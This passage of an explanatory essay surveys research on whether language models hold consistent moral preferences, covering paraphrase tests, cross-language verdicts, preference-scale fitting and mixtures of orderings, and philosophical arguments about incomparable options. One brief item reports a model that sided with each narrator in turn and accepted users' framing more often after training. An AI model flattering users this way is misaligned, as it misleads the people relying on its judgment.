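- across related questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal;
- between multiple-choice answers and open-ended arguments, which Llama 3 sorted by the side they favoured;
- across English, Chinese, German and Japanese.

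They ran each prompt once, at temperature zero. For multiple-choice questions they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option, such as 70% for supporting euthanasia and 30% for opposing it. They then compared these distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with midpoint M = ½(P + Q), the definition is:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / M(c)), summed over the options c

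With more than two versions, they find the central distribution that lies closest on average to all of them, and the score is the average distance from that centre. A score of 0 means that the probabilities never changed. The worst possible score with two options is about 0.46, for a model that is certain of one answer in half the versions and certain of the opposite in the rest. (That ceiling matches the square root of the divergence, with natural logarithms.)

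Reading the probabilities directly removes sampling randomness from the multiple-choice results. However, a model that gives each option 50% in every version then scores 0, as if it were perfectly consistent.

The main models were GPT-4o and open models with 34 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi. Moore and colleagues left most smaller models out of the main comparison because those models handled the multiple-choice format poorly or favoured options based on their position. They also recruited 165 people in the United States, 84 of whom answered related questions on a topic and 81 of whom answered paraphrases.

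The large models were about as consistent as the people, or more so. On related questions, the average inconsistency score was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3. The comparison somewhat favors the models because people could answer only yes or no, so slight wavering could reverse a person's answer but would shift a model's probabilities only a little. Models were usually less consistent when they wrote open-ended arguments.

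The researchers also compared base models, trained only to continue text, with versions fine-tuned to act as assistants. Base models were more consistent, except that the fine-tuned Llama 3 did better on paraphrases. The base Llama 3 averaged 0.12 on related questions. It scored about 0.2 on euthanasia, compared with about 0.4 for the fine-tuned version, and about 0.1 on women's rights, compared with about 0. Moore and colleagues could not explain the difference because the developers had not published their fine-tuning data. Base models may be more consistent because they spread their probabilities more evenly, which leaves less room for a large swing.

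### Does controversy point to rival premises?

Models were less consistent on controversial topics. Fine-tuned Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, though for GPT-4o the gap was only about 17%. MacIntyre would expect rival premises on a question like euthanasia, so the inconsistency could be a sign of incommensurability, but there are several other possible explanations.

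A model may simply be closer to evenly split on these topics. If a new wording gives "yes" the same small boost on two questions, it might raise a probability of 50% to 62% but raise 98% only to about 99%. An irrelevant change in wording therefore shifts the probability much more on a close question, whatever made it close.

Some of the related questions are not equivalent. Moore and colleagues point out that a person can think euthanasia is morally wrong and still want it to be legal. A model that gives those two answers hasn't contradicted itself, but its score gets worse.

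Controversial and uncontroversial questions also differ in how often "yes" means support for the topic. Among the American questions in English, "yes" meant support in 94% of the uncontroversial ones and 65% of the controversial ones. A model that said yes to everything would therefore look more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. This may explain part of the gap on related questions, but it can't explain the gap on paraphrases, where "yes" always means the same thing.

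Even when the wording stays the same, a model's answers can vary more on some subjects than on others. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (2026), gave six models the same 90 short scenarios five times and changed only their order. Their reliability score is 1 when a model rates each scenario identically every time. GPT-4 scored 0.84 on scenarios about sanctity but 0.46 on those about loyalty, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.60 and 0.05. Part of this gap may be statistical, because the models rated most breaches of loyalty as only mildly wrong, and small variations lower the score more when ratings are close together. Still, a tester who reworded these scenarios and found more flips on loyalty could easily mistake the models' ordinary variation for a moral conflict.

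Controversy is also a poor guide to incommensurability, since people who share a standard can still disagree, for example about whether the death penalty deters murder. In this benchmark, GPT-4 decided which topics were controversial, and human annotators rated 46% of its "uncontroversial" question sets as controversial.

The results for base models also count against the inference that the models absorbed rival moral traditions from their training text. Base models learned from much the same text, so they should show the same pattern, but their inconsistency was fairly even across topics. Either fine-tuning created most of the variation between topics or the base models' flatter probabilities hid it, and the scores cannot distinguish these explanations.

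Moore and colleagues ran one test that bears more directly on premises. They gave the models a standard questionnaire about human values and added the name of a value, such as "universalism", to the prompt. If the models' answers followed from values, naming the relevant value should have changed them most, but naming unrelated values changed them more. However, a single word is a weak way to supply a premise.

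### Scoring rules of thumb

In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) tried to compare the principles behind the answers. They had the open model Vicuna-13B write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, and gave these to eleven models. For each answer, a language model wrote the "rule of thumb" that the answer seemed to follow. Software turned each rule into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to rules with similar meanings, and the score measures how similar a question's five rules are.

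The score uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between rules i and j. Each rule's share is its total similarity to the set, divided by the sum of these totals:

pᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Bonagiri and colleagues multiply it by the average similarity, divide by log n, where n is the number of rules, and subtract the result from 1.

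The entropy is a flawed measure of agreement because it is highest when every rule has the same share, which happens both when all five rules are identical and when no two have anything in common. Only the average similarity distinguishes these cases. Five identical rules also would not score 1 on the published formula, although the researchers intend high scores to mean consistency. The scores are best read as rough measures of similarity. When calculated from the rules, they had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments of whether two answers meant the same, compared with 0.53 for BERTScore, an existing similarity measure.

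GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest on the answers themselves, with 0.681, followed by GPT-4 with 0.641. On the rules, they scored 0.478 and 0.438. The smallest model, OPT-125M, scored about 0.25 on both.

Bonagiri and colleagues compared five repeats of one question with five paraphrases of it at different temperatures. As the temperature rose, the repeats became less consistent, as expected from random sampling, but the consistency score for paraphrases hardly changed. They conclude that the inconsistency comes from the model itself and that lowering the temperature won't remove it. The result suggests that wording affects the answers beyond random sampling, but doesn't show whether wording does so through moral premises or something else.

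They also told GPT-3.5 which rule of thumb to follow, and its score on 500 questions rose from 0.438 to 0.548. Rival premises would explain the rise, since the prompt now specifies which premise to use. But a rule in the prompt also gives all five answers a common vocabulary, so they may resemble one another more even if their verdicts still differ. Two rules can also differ without conflicting. Most people accept both "be honest with your friends" and "don't hurt people needlessly", though the two are far apart in meaning.

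### When a paraphrase adds a moral consideration

These tests assume that every version asks the same question, so a paraphrase must change the words without changing any morally relevant detail. Replacing "do you think" with "in your view" clearly does this. Moore and colleagues read all their English paraphrases and removed three that changed the meaning. One asked whether offering undocumented immigrants a route to citizenship is the government's "responsibility", where the original asked whether the government should provide one. Someone might think the government should do so out of generosity but has no responsibility to. In the other three languages, human annotators judged that only 69% of the paraphrase sets asked the same thing throughout.

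The difficulty is greatest where premises are incommensurable. Someone who argues from the mother's rights might accept "end a pregnancy" as a neutral description of abortion, while someone who argues that abortion is murder might say it leaves out the main fact. If the tester changes the wording to "kill an unborn child", the first person will say that the tester has added a premise. They disagree about which details matter, so there may be no wording that both accept as neutral. Nokhiz and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing answers within one ethical framework.

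Van Nuenen and Sachdeva separate edits that should leave a dilemma unchanged from edits that add to it. For the second kind, they inserted a sentence such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" into a Reddit post. These cues flipped 10.8% of verdicts, compared with an average of 8.3% from noise. Such flips are not necessarily errors, because a history of overreacting is evidence about the narrator.

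One of their cases shows how hard the results are to interpret. A man's girlfriend gets anxious after caffeine. When she asks him for tea, he asks whether she is sure, and she feels judged. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question, which asked whether he was wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek V3 wrote that he should have respected his girlfriend's autonomy.

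The models may have switched from a premise about care to one about autonomy, or they may have kept the same premises and treated his confidence as a bad sign. The explanations can't show which happened, because the models gave their verdicts first and could have found reasons afterwards.

Even edits meant to preserve the dilemma may change it. To retell a post in the first person without the forum's jargon, the researchers ended it with "Am I at fault?" instead of asking whether the narrator was "the asshole". This version changed 21.3% of verdicts. But the two questions differ, since someone can be within his rights and still behave badly. Two reviewers agreed that all 100 edited posts they checked kept the core conflict, but the verdict words may still have changed meaning.

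Changes to the instructions give cleaner evidence because they leave the story unchanged. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put instructions. In GPT-4.1, the least noisy of their models, this flipped 39% of verdicts, about ten times the model's noise level. The comparison used only 100 posts, with equal numbers from each category of blame, which gives extra weight to the kinds of verdict that flip most often. Even so, a change that large is unlikely to come from noise or a new moral consideration.

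Improving one kind of consistency may not improve another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a training method that reduced how often reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in ambiguous scenarios, from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the trained model accepted the user's framing 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%. When given each side's account of a conflict in turn, it still sided with the narrator both times in 44% of cases.

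### Changing the language

Translation is harder to control than paraphrase, because the language may affect how a model reads a story or how it reasons about it. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the language of the story and the language of the reasoning separately, so a model might read an English story and reason in Chinese, or the reverse. The study tested 13 models, nine of them in all four combinations, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. The stories were 847 Reddit dilemmas and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection.

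On the Reddit stories, changing the language of reasoning shifted the share of narrators a model blamed by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. The figures for the Chinese stories were nearly the same. Some models kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English, but among those that complied, the language of reasoning still had the larger effect.

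Li and colleagues ran each prompt once at temperature zero, so there was little random variation to cause the shifts, but the results don't show how close each verdict was to going the other way. If the shifts came from rival premises, a model's priorities should change with the language. To check this, they scored each story for moral concerns such as care, equality and loyalty, and calculated how strongly each concern predicted blame. The ranking of the concerns stayed much the same across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88, but the models' overall severity changed.

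In their discussion section, Li and colleagues say that the models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese, but in their conclusion they write that the reasoning language "activates genuinely different moral frameworks on identical facts". The statistics fit the first reading better, although averages over hundreds of stories could hide a change of premise in a few. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long as the English, and shorter reasoning was associated with more lenient verdicts, so length may explain some of the leniency.

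### Changing the length

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short answers with long ones in small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and OLMo. For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Saying that Emma should disclose her illness, for example, counted as favouring honesty and courage over privacy. Nair and Wang then used a rating system designed for team games to work out how strongly each model favoured each of 301 values. For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with those for their preferred values first. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value that tended to appear early counted as a strong preference.

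The two sets of preferences were only weakly correlated. Training the models to act as assistants improved the match somewhat. Lists of 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with lists of 5.

A model that started from privacy when it had to choose and from honesty when it could argue at length would produce this pattern. But the researchers also extracted the values differently from the short and long answers. A decisive argument may come last in a list, and a model may choose an action for a reason that is not among the values attached to that action. Nair and Wang also compared ten long answers to the same prompt, sampled at temperature 0.9. OLMo's preferences varied so much between these answers that noise alone could explain the weak match between its long and short answers.

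## Experiments that collect many choices and look for an ordering

Rewording tests examine one case at a time, so a model can pass them all and still give contradictory verdicts across cases. Suppose its answers rank betraying a friend as worse than defying a parent, and defying a parent as worse than mocking a stranger. If they also rank mocking the stranger as worse than betraying the friend, the three comparisons cannot all be true, even if the model repeats each one consistently.

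To find conflicts like this, researchers make a model choose one option from each of many pairs. They then check whether a single ranking of the options could have produced the choices, or whether several rankings explain them better.

### Putting every option on one scale

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. When preferences over a finite list of options meet both conditions, we can give each option a number so that the chooser always prefers the option with the higher number. No such numbers exist for someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She would pay a little to swap B for A, A for C and C for B, and could repeat this cycle indefinitely, losing money each time.

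Real choosers waver, so researchers usually fit a model that predicts how often one option beats another. In the Bradley–Terry model, each option i has a score θᵢ, and the probability of choosing i over j depends on the gap between their scores:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A gap of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Thurstone's model is similar but treats each option's value as a random quantity with an average μ and a spread σ. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

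P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Both models assume that loyalty, money and human lives can all be placed on a common scale, and that only their positions on it affect the choice.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the choices of 23 language models, from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked the models which of two they would prefer. They asked most questions ten times, presented each pair in both orders, and fitted Thurstone's model to the choices.

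Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triads formed a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles. The fitted scale also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting, and its predictions were more accurate for larger models. The researchers used the scale to calculate exchange rates, by which GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

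The low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of consistent values than it seems, because the list of outcomes ranges from a free kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Most triads from such a list contain large differences, and even a chooser with muddled values will rank those consistently. Conflicts between values are more likely to show up in choices between options that are close together.

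When two outcomes were close, some models kept choosing the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to choose, so they average the two orders and record a preference of 50%. The scale fits better as a result, which supports their interpretation. But a model that switched at random between two opposite rankings would also score 50%, and after averaging the two cases look the same. (The forced choice also leaves no room to say that two options are incomparable, which takes a different kind of experiment.)

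The main finding holds up in newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, using outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The fitted scales predicted 94.4% of the withheld choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome type.

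### How consistent rankings can add up to a cycle

A cycle can arise even when each choice follows a clear criterion. Suppose three patients, A, B and C, need the same liver, and a chatbot picks one of three criteria at random each time a doctor asks about two of them. Years of life gained ranks them A, B, C; time on the waiting list ranks them B, C, A; and urgency ranks them C, A, B. Over many questions, the chatbot will tend to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each about two-thirds of the time.

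| Criterion | Ordering | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained | A-B-C | yes | yes | no |
| Waiting time | B-C-A | no | yes | yes |
| Urgency | C-A-B | yes | no | yes |
| **Probability** | | **2/3** | **2/3** | **2/3** |

Each ordering is transitive, but the chatbot prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3, so its choices taken together form a cycle. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in voting, where one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

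No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best fit on a single scale gives all three patients the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The chatbot would then appear indifferent, although each criterion gives a definite answer every time.

Average win rates fail in the same way. In the example, each patient wins half of all comparisons, which looks like a three-way tie. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used average win rates to rank four groups of values in the choices of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit. All three models put exploration and growth above benevolence and connection. This is a useful summary of their advice, but average win rates would produce a ranking or a tie even if the underlying choices were cyclical.

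A mixture of orderings can explain some cycles but not all. No single ordering can put A over B, B over C and C over A, so each ordering satisfies at most two of the three. Under a mixture, the probabilities of these three choices therefore add up to at most 2, whatever the orderings and their weights. In the liver example they add up to exactly 2. If a chatbot made each of the three choices 90% of the time, the total would be 2.7, which no mixture of orderings could explain.

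A single rule can produce a cycle of that stronger kind. Under the hospital rule, waiting time decides only between patients who would gain about the same number of years. Suppose "about the same" means within five years. Dora would gain 10 years and has waited three, Emil would gain 13 and has waited two, and Finn would gain 16 and has waited one. Dora beats Emil and Emil beats Finn on waiting time, since the gains in each pair are only three years apart. But Finn beats Dora because he would gain six years more. The rule settles every pair with certainty, and everyone in the hospital may accept it, yet the choices form a cycle. A cycle therefore doesn't prove that the choices rest on rival premises.

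Rival premises may also produce no cycle. Suppose a model ranks three policies A-B-C when it argues from one set of premises, which it does 60% of the time, and C-B-A when it argues from a rival set. It will prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 60% of the time. These choices look like a single, weakly held ranking, even though the two sets of premises put every pair of policies in opposite order. Two directly opposed views are therefore easier to miss than three that partly overlap.

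### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether language models' choices come from one ordering or several. They used seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks:

- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, taken from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on self-driving cars;
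- which of two jokes is funnier;
- which of two American cities has more residents;
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

Fifty items make 1,225 pairs. The researchers presented each pair to the model repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, and labelled the items with random letters.

They first tested whether one noisy ordering could explain the results. If noise affects every option equally, the model should choose more reliably between options that are further apart in the ranking. For example, if a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. If the model chooses A over C only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged these shortfalls over all triads of options.

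Some shortfall will arise by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers ranked the items by average win rate and fitted the best curve for predicting the probability of winning from the gap in win rate, assuming only that the curve rises. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real ones. The real shortfalls were larger than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task.

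The excess remained when they analysed each wording and order separately. On the Moral Machine, it ranged from about 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices if the noise is independent and the same for every option. The condition matters because Mazeika and colleagues' version of Thurstone's model gives each option its own spread. Suppose A ranks just above B, with both values steady, while C ranks just below them and its value fluctuates widely. A might beat B 92% of the time but C only 58% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the options have a single ranking.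 But unequal noise cannot produce a true majority cycle such as the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

The researchers' own explanation is that each model contains several orderings. It learned from millions of authors with incompatible values, and its later training combined the judgments of many raters. To test this, they fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) Bₖ(i, j) ]

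Here πₖ is the weight of ordering k, Bₖ(i, j) is the Bradley–Terry probability calculated from that ordering's scores, and αₖ is the probability that the choice is a coin toss. The researchers included αₖ because models often refuse to choose between people and may describe their picks as random. For each comparison, the mixture draws an ordering and then makes a choice from it.

The weights can be very uneven, so the researchers report an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ). This is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two orderings share it equally. The table gives their estimates, with an asterisk marking any fit that did not converge properly.

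| | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

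The figure for people pools the answers of many Moral Machine participants, so it describes a crowd. The crowd's main ordering, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal over children and pregnant women. A third has the remaining 15%. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the crowd's main one, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B's orderings match neither of the crowd's two main ones and are hard to interpret. For example, one favors sparing a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller.

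The highest figures need caution because the researchers allowed at most five orderings, and DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 is close to that limit. In tests on artificial data with a known number of orderings, the method worked well for up to four orderings but less well for five, and it also did poorly when choices were mostly random. The two analyses are hard to reconcile for Gemma 4 31B. The mixture analysis found one ordering on the Moral Machine, but the model's choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity by about three percentage points more than chance would explain, so something other than a mixture of orderings must be contributing to the shortfall.

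A mixture has more parameters than a single scale and will always fit the data at least as well, so Chawla and colleagues also compared how well each predicted choices it had not been fitted to. They divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choices in each group from models fitted to the other four. If a language model has compared A with C and C with B, a good account of its preferences should predict how it will choose between A and B. In most cases, the mixture predicted the left-out choices at least as well as the single scale. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent on populations and jokes.

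The researchers say the gains were small because the models mostly had close to one ordering on populations and jokes. But they estimate that four of the seven models had more than two orderings on populations. For those models, the extra orderings seem to have done little to improve the predictions.

### The same result on questions of fact

City populations are an important control because everyone agrees that a census can settle which of two cities is larger, so there are no rival moral premises. Yet OLMo 3 7B had 4.86 effective orderings on populations, twice as many as on the Moral Machine.

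Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering placed Denver 41st of the 50 cities, while two other orderings, with 41% of the weight between them, placed it third, almost level with New York. The model seems to have switched between two conflicting estimates of Denver's size. Qwen 2.5 14B did much the same with Louisville. The errors are consistent enough to form separate rankings, but looking up the cities' populations would correct them.

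The researchers nevertheless interpret several orderings on moral questions as value pluralism. Their evidence is weaker here, because the method gives the same kind of result for populations. We distinguish the two cases only because we know that populations have a right answer and believe that the moral dilemmas may not. A model could be confused about morality in the same way that DeepSeek-R1 14B is confused about Denver's population.

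Only Gemma 3 12B had several orderings on the Moral Machine and a single one on each factual task, the pattern we would expect if its values conflicted while its knowledge was stable. But its moral orderings are also the ones the researchers found hard to interpret, so even this case gives little support to the idea of rival moral systems.

Chawla and colleagues name three limitations. They cannot separate a mixture of orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. Their formula leaves out other influences, such as the order in which a prompt lists the options. They also have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models, and they suggest looking for it in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

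### A stricter test on larger models

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found much less support for mixtures. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with extended reasoning switched off. The models chose which of two one-sentence scenarios was morally worse. Each scenario broke one principle from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into types. The seven principles were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

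The researchers presented all 21 pairs of the seven principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read each model's probabilities for the answers "1" and "2" directly, so they did not need to repeat any question.

They then compared each set with two accounts of a chooser whose choices vary, which *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) also sets out for language models. In the first, the chooser has one ranking and follows it at least half the time on every pair. In the second, the chooser draws from several rankings, so its probabilities must respect the limit of 2 on every cycle and meet some further conditions on larger sets. Neither account implies the other. A model that always chooses A over B and B over C but is split evenly between A and C fits only the first account,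 because every ranking that puts A over B and B over C also puts A over C.

Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking and only 13 fitted a mixture. When the researchers required the model to follow its ranking at least 90% of the time, eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the two scenarios changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one severity level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

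Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies do. The averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and the four rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. None of Gemini's individual sets had fitted a mixture, but its average did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the average did not match any of the individual sets. Averaging can create this order because it pulls conflicting probabilities towards 50%, and three probabilities of 50% add up to 1.5, well within the limit for a mixture.

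This is a problem for Chawla and colleagues' count of orderings, because they pooled the answers from all eight combinations of wording and order before fitting the mixture. They checked each combination for intransitivity but did not report how many orderings each contained. Some of the orderings may therefore come from different prompts.

The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because they used different models and different moral questions, and Chawla and colleagues let the reasoning models think before answering. Wasson and colleagues note that they relied on human ratings to match their scenarios for severity, and that physical harms were rated worse than disloyalty at every level. The ranking of principles may partly reflect how bad the examples were.

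### What one ordering or several would prove

If one ordering explained all of a model's choices, its comparisons would not contradict one another and we could predict the choices it had not yet made, but the ordering could still be wrong. OLMo 3 7B, for example, had a single ordering of half-lives, and Chawla and colleagues suspect that models like it have one uninformative ranking because they have too little information about isotopes to form conflicting rankings.

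A single ordering also doesn't show that the model weighed moral values, or that its ranking would guide anything besides further choices of the same kind. Zhou and Ackerman fitted scales that predicted the models' choices well, then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. In 51.2% of comparisons, judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for an outcome the model ranked highly, which is no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time.

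A single ordering also doesn't show that people share a standard, just as the steady views of MacIntyre's pacifist don't. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering on the Moral Machine places it with the largest group in the crowd, but gives people who would protect doctors and executives no reason to think they are wrong.

If a model's choices fit several orderings, its inconsistency has a pattern, and each part of the pattern is coherent by itself. We would expect this if the model argued from rival premises, but an ordering only ranks options and doesn't identify the premises behind the ranking. Someone might spare a child because the child has more years left to live, or because adults have a special duty to protect children. Those two premises produce much the same ranking of pedestrians, but they conflict over a child who has only a few months to live.

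Even if we knew the premises, we could not tell from the choices whether a shared standard could rank them. The weights πₖ measure how often a model uses each ordering, and having 59% of the weight rather than 26% does not make an ordering more justified. To judge that, we would at least need to see the reasons behind the choices. Some models in Chawla and colleagues' study wrote out their reasoning before answering, but the researchers recorded only the letter of the option each model chose.

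## Experiments on options that resist comparison

When a model picks X over Y half the time, it may rank them as equally good, or it may have no way to rank them. Forced choices look the same in both cases, but a philosophical argument for telling the cases apart can be turned into an experiment.

### The small-improvement argument

The student who cannot rank medicine against music, even with a higher salary for doctors, resembles a well-known example that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave in 1986, of a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. In 2002 the philosopher Ruth Chang named the reasoning behind such examples the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives its general form. Let X⁺ be a slightly improved version of X:

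1. X is neither better nor worse than Y.
2. X⁺ is better than X.
3. X⁺ is not better than Y.
4. If X and Y were equally good, anything better than X would also be better than Y.
5. So if X and Y were equally good, X⁺ would be better than Y, which contradicts 3.
6. Therefore X is not better than Y, not worse, and not equally good.

Step 4 is obvious for quantities such as weight. If two bags weigh the same and you put a coin in one, that bag is now heavier than the other. Bags that failed this test could not have weighed the same.

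The improvement has to be small. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, imagine Patricia choosing between life as an artist and life as a banker, where an extra $1,000 in salary would not settle the matter but a much larger sum might. The comparison must also specify the respect in which one option is better, since the banker's life may well be better in income without being better overall.

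Chang (2002) accepts the conclusion but denies that such options are beyond comparison. *The possibility of parity* proposes a fourth relation, "on a par". For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. A series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, could end with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and Chang thinks a small difference in creativity cannot make two artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. The experiment below doesn't need to decide whether she is right, because options on a par are still neither better than one another nor equally good.

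Vagueness is a more serious problem. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. If this is one, it is neither true nor false that the lawyer's career is better, but steps 1 and 3 need it to be false. *The small improvement argument* (2008) therefore concludes that the argument does not establish incomparability in the strict sense, and Gustafsson (2013) also thinks it fails if some of the comparisons are indeterminate.

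Tarsney and colleagues argue against incomparability itself. Suppose a coin toss will decide two people's careers under one of two plans. Under the first, one becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin decides which. Under the second, heads makes both of them artists with an extra $1,000 each, and tails makes both bankers. Each person has an even chance of either career under both plans, but only the second adds a chance of the extra $1,000, so it is better for each of them. Yet if the careers are incomparable, no possible outcome of the second plan is better than any possible outcome of the first. Defenders of incomparability therefore have to explain how the second plan can still be better. Tarsney and colleagues think the defenders' most natural reply is to accept that a gamble can be better even when none of its outcomes is.

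### A procedure for choosers

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot which of two patients should get a liver, and lets it answer "neither has the stronger claim". Grace would gain 12 years and has waited one. Hugo would gain eight and has waited three. If the chatbot answers "neither", the doctor can continue:

1. Compare Grace with a patient who is just like her but would gain 12 years and three months. The chatbot should prefer the second patient, which shows that three months matter to it.
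2. Compare that second patient with Hugo.
3. Give Hugo the extra three months instead, and compare him with the original Grace.

If the chatbot still answers "neither" in the last two comparisons, it wasn't treating Grace and Hugo as equals.

A chatbot that answers "neither" might just be reluctant to judge between patients. The doctor can check this with an easy pair, such as a patient who would gain 20 years and has waited five against one who would gain two and has waited a month. A chatbot that answers "neither" here as well is avoiding the question. It might instead be undecided, which more time or more facts may resolve, so the doctor should repeat the question with both. Vagueness is the hardest explanation to exclude. A chooser who thinks it is false that Grace has the stronger claim and one who thinks it is indeterminate whether she does will both answer "neither", and no pattern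 of choices obviously distinguishes them.

The test can also use forced choices, but the results then show less. If Grace and Hugo each win half the time, they have the same score on a Bradley–Terry scale, so the improved Grace should beat Hugo as often as she beats the original Grace. If she beats the original 95% of the time but Hugo only 50%, a single scale doesn't fit the choices. However, a chatbot that tossed a coin between two rankings, one by years gained and one by waiting time, would produce similar figures, because three months would not change the order in either ranking. Allowing the answer "neither" helps distinguish the two cases, since the coin-tossing chatbot would always name a patient.

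### Experiments with two urns

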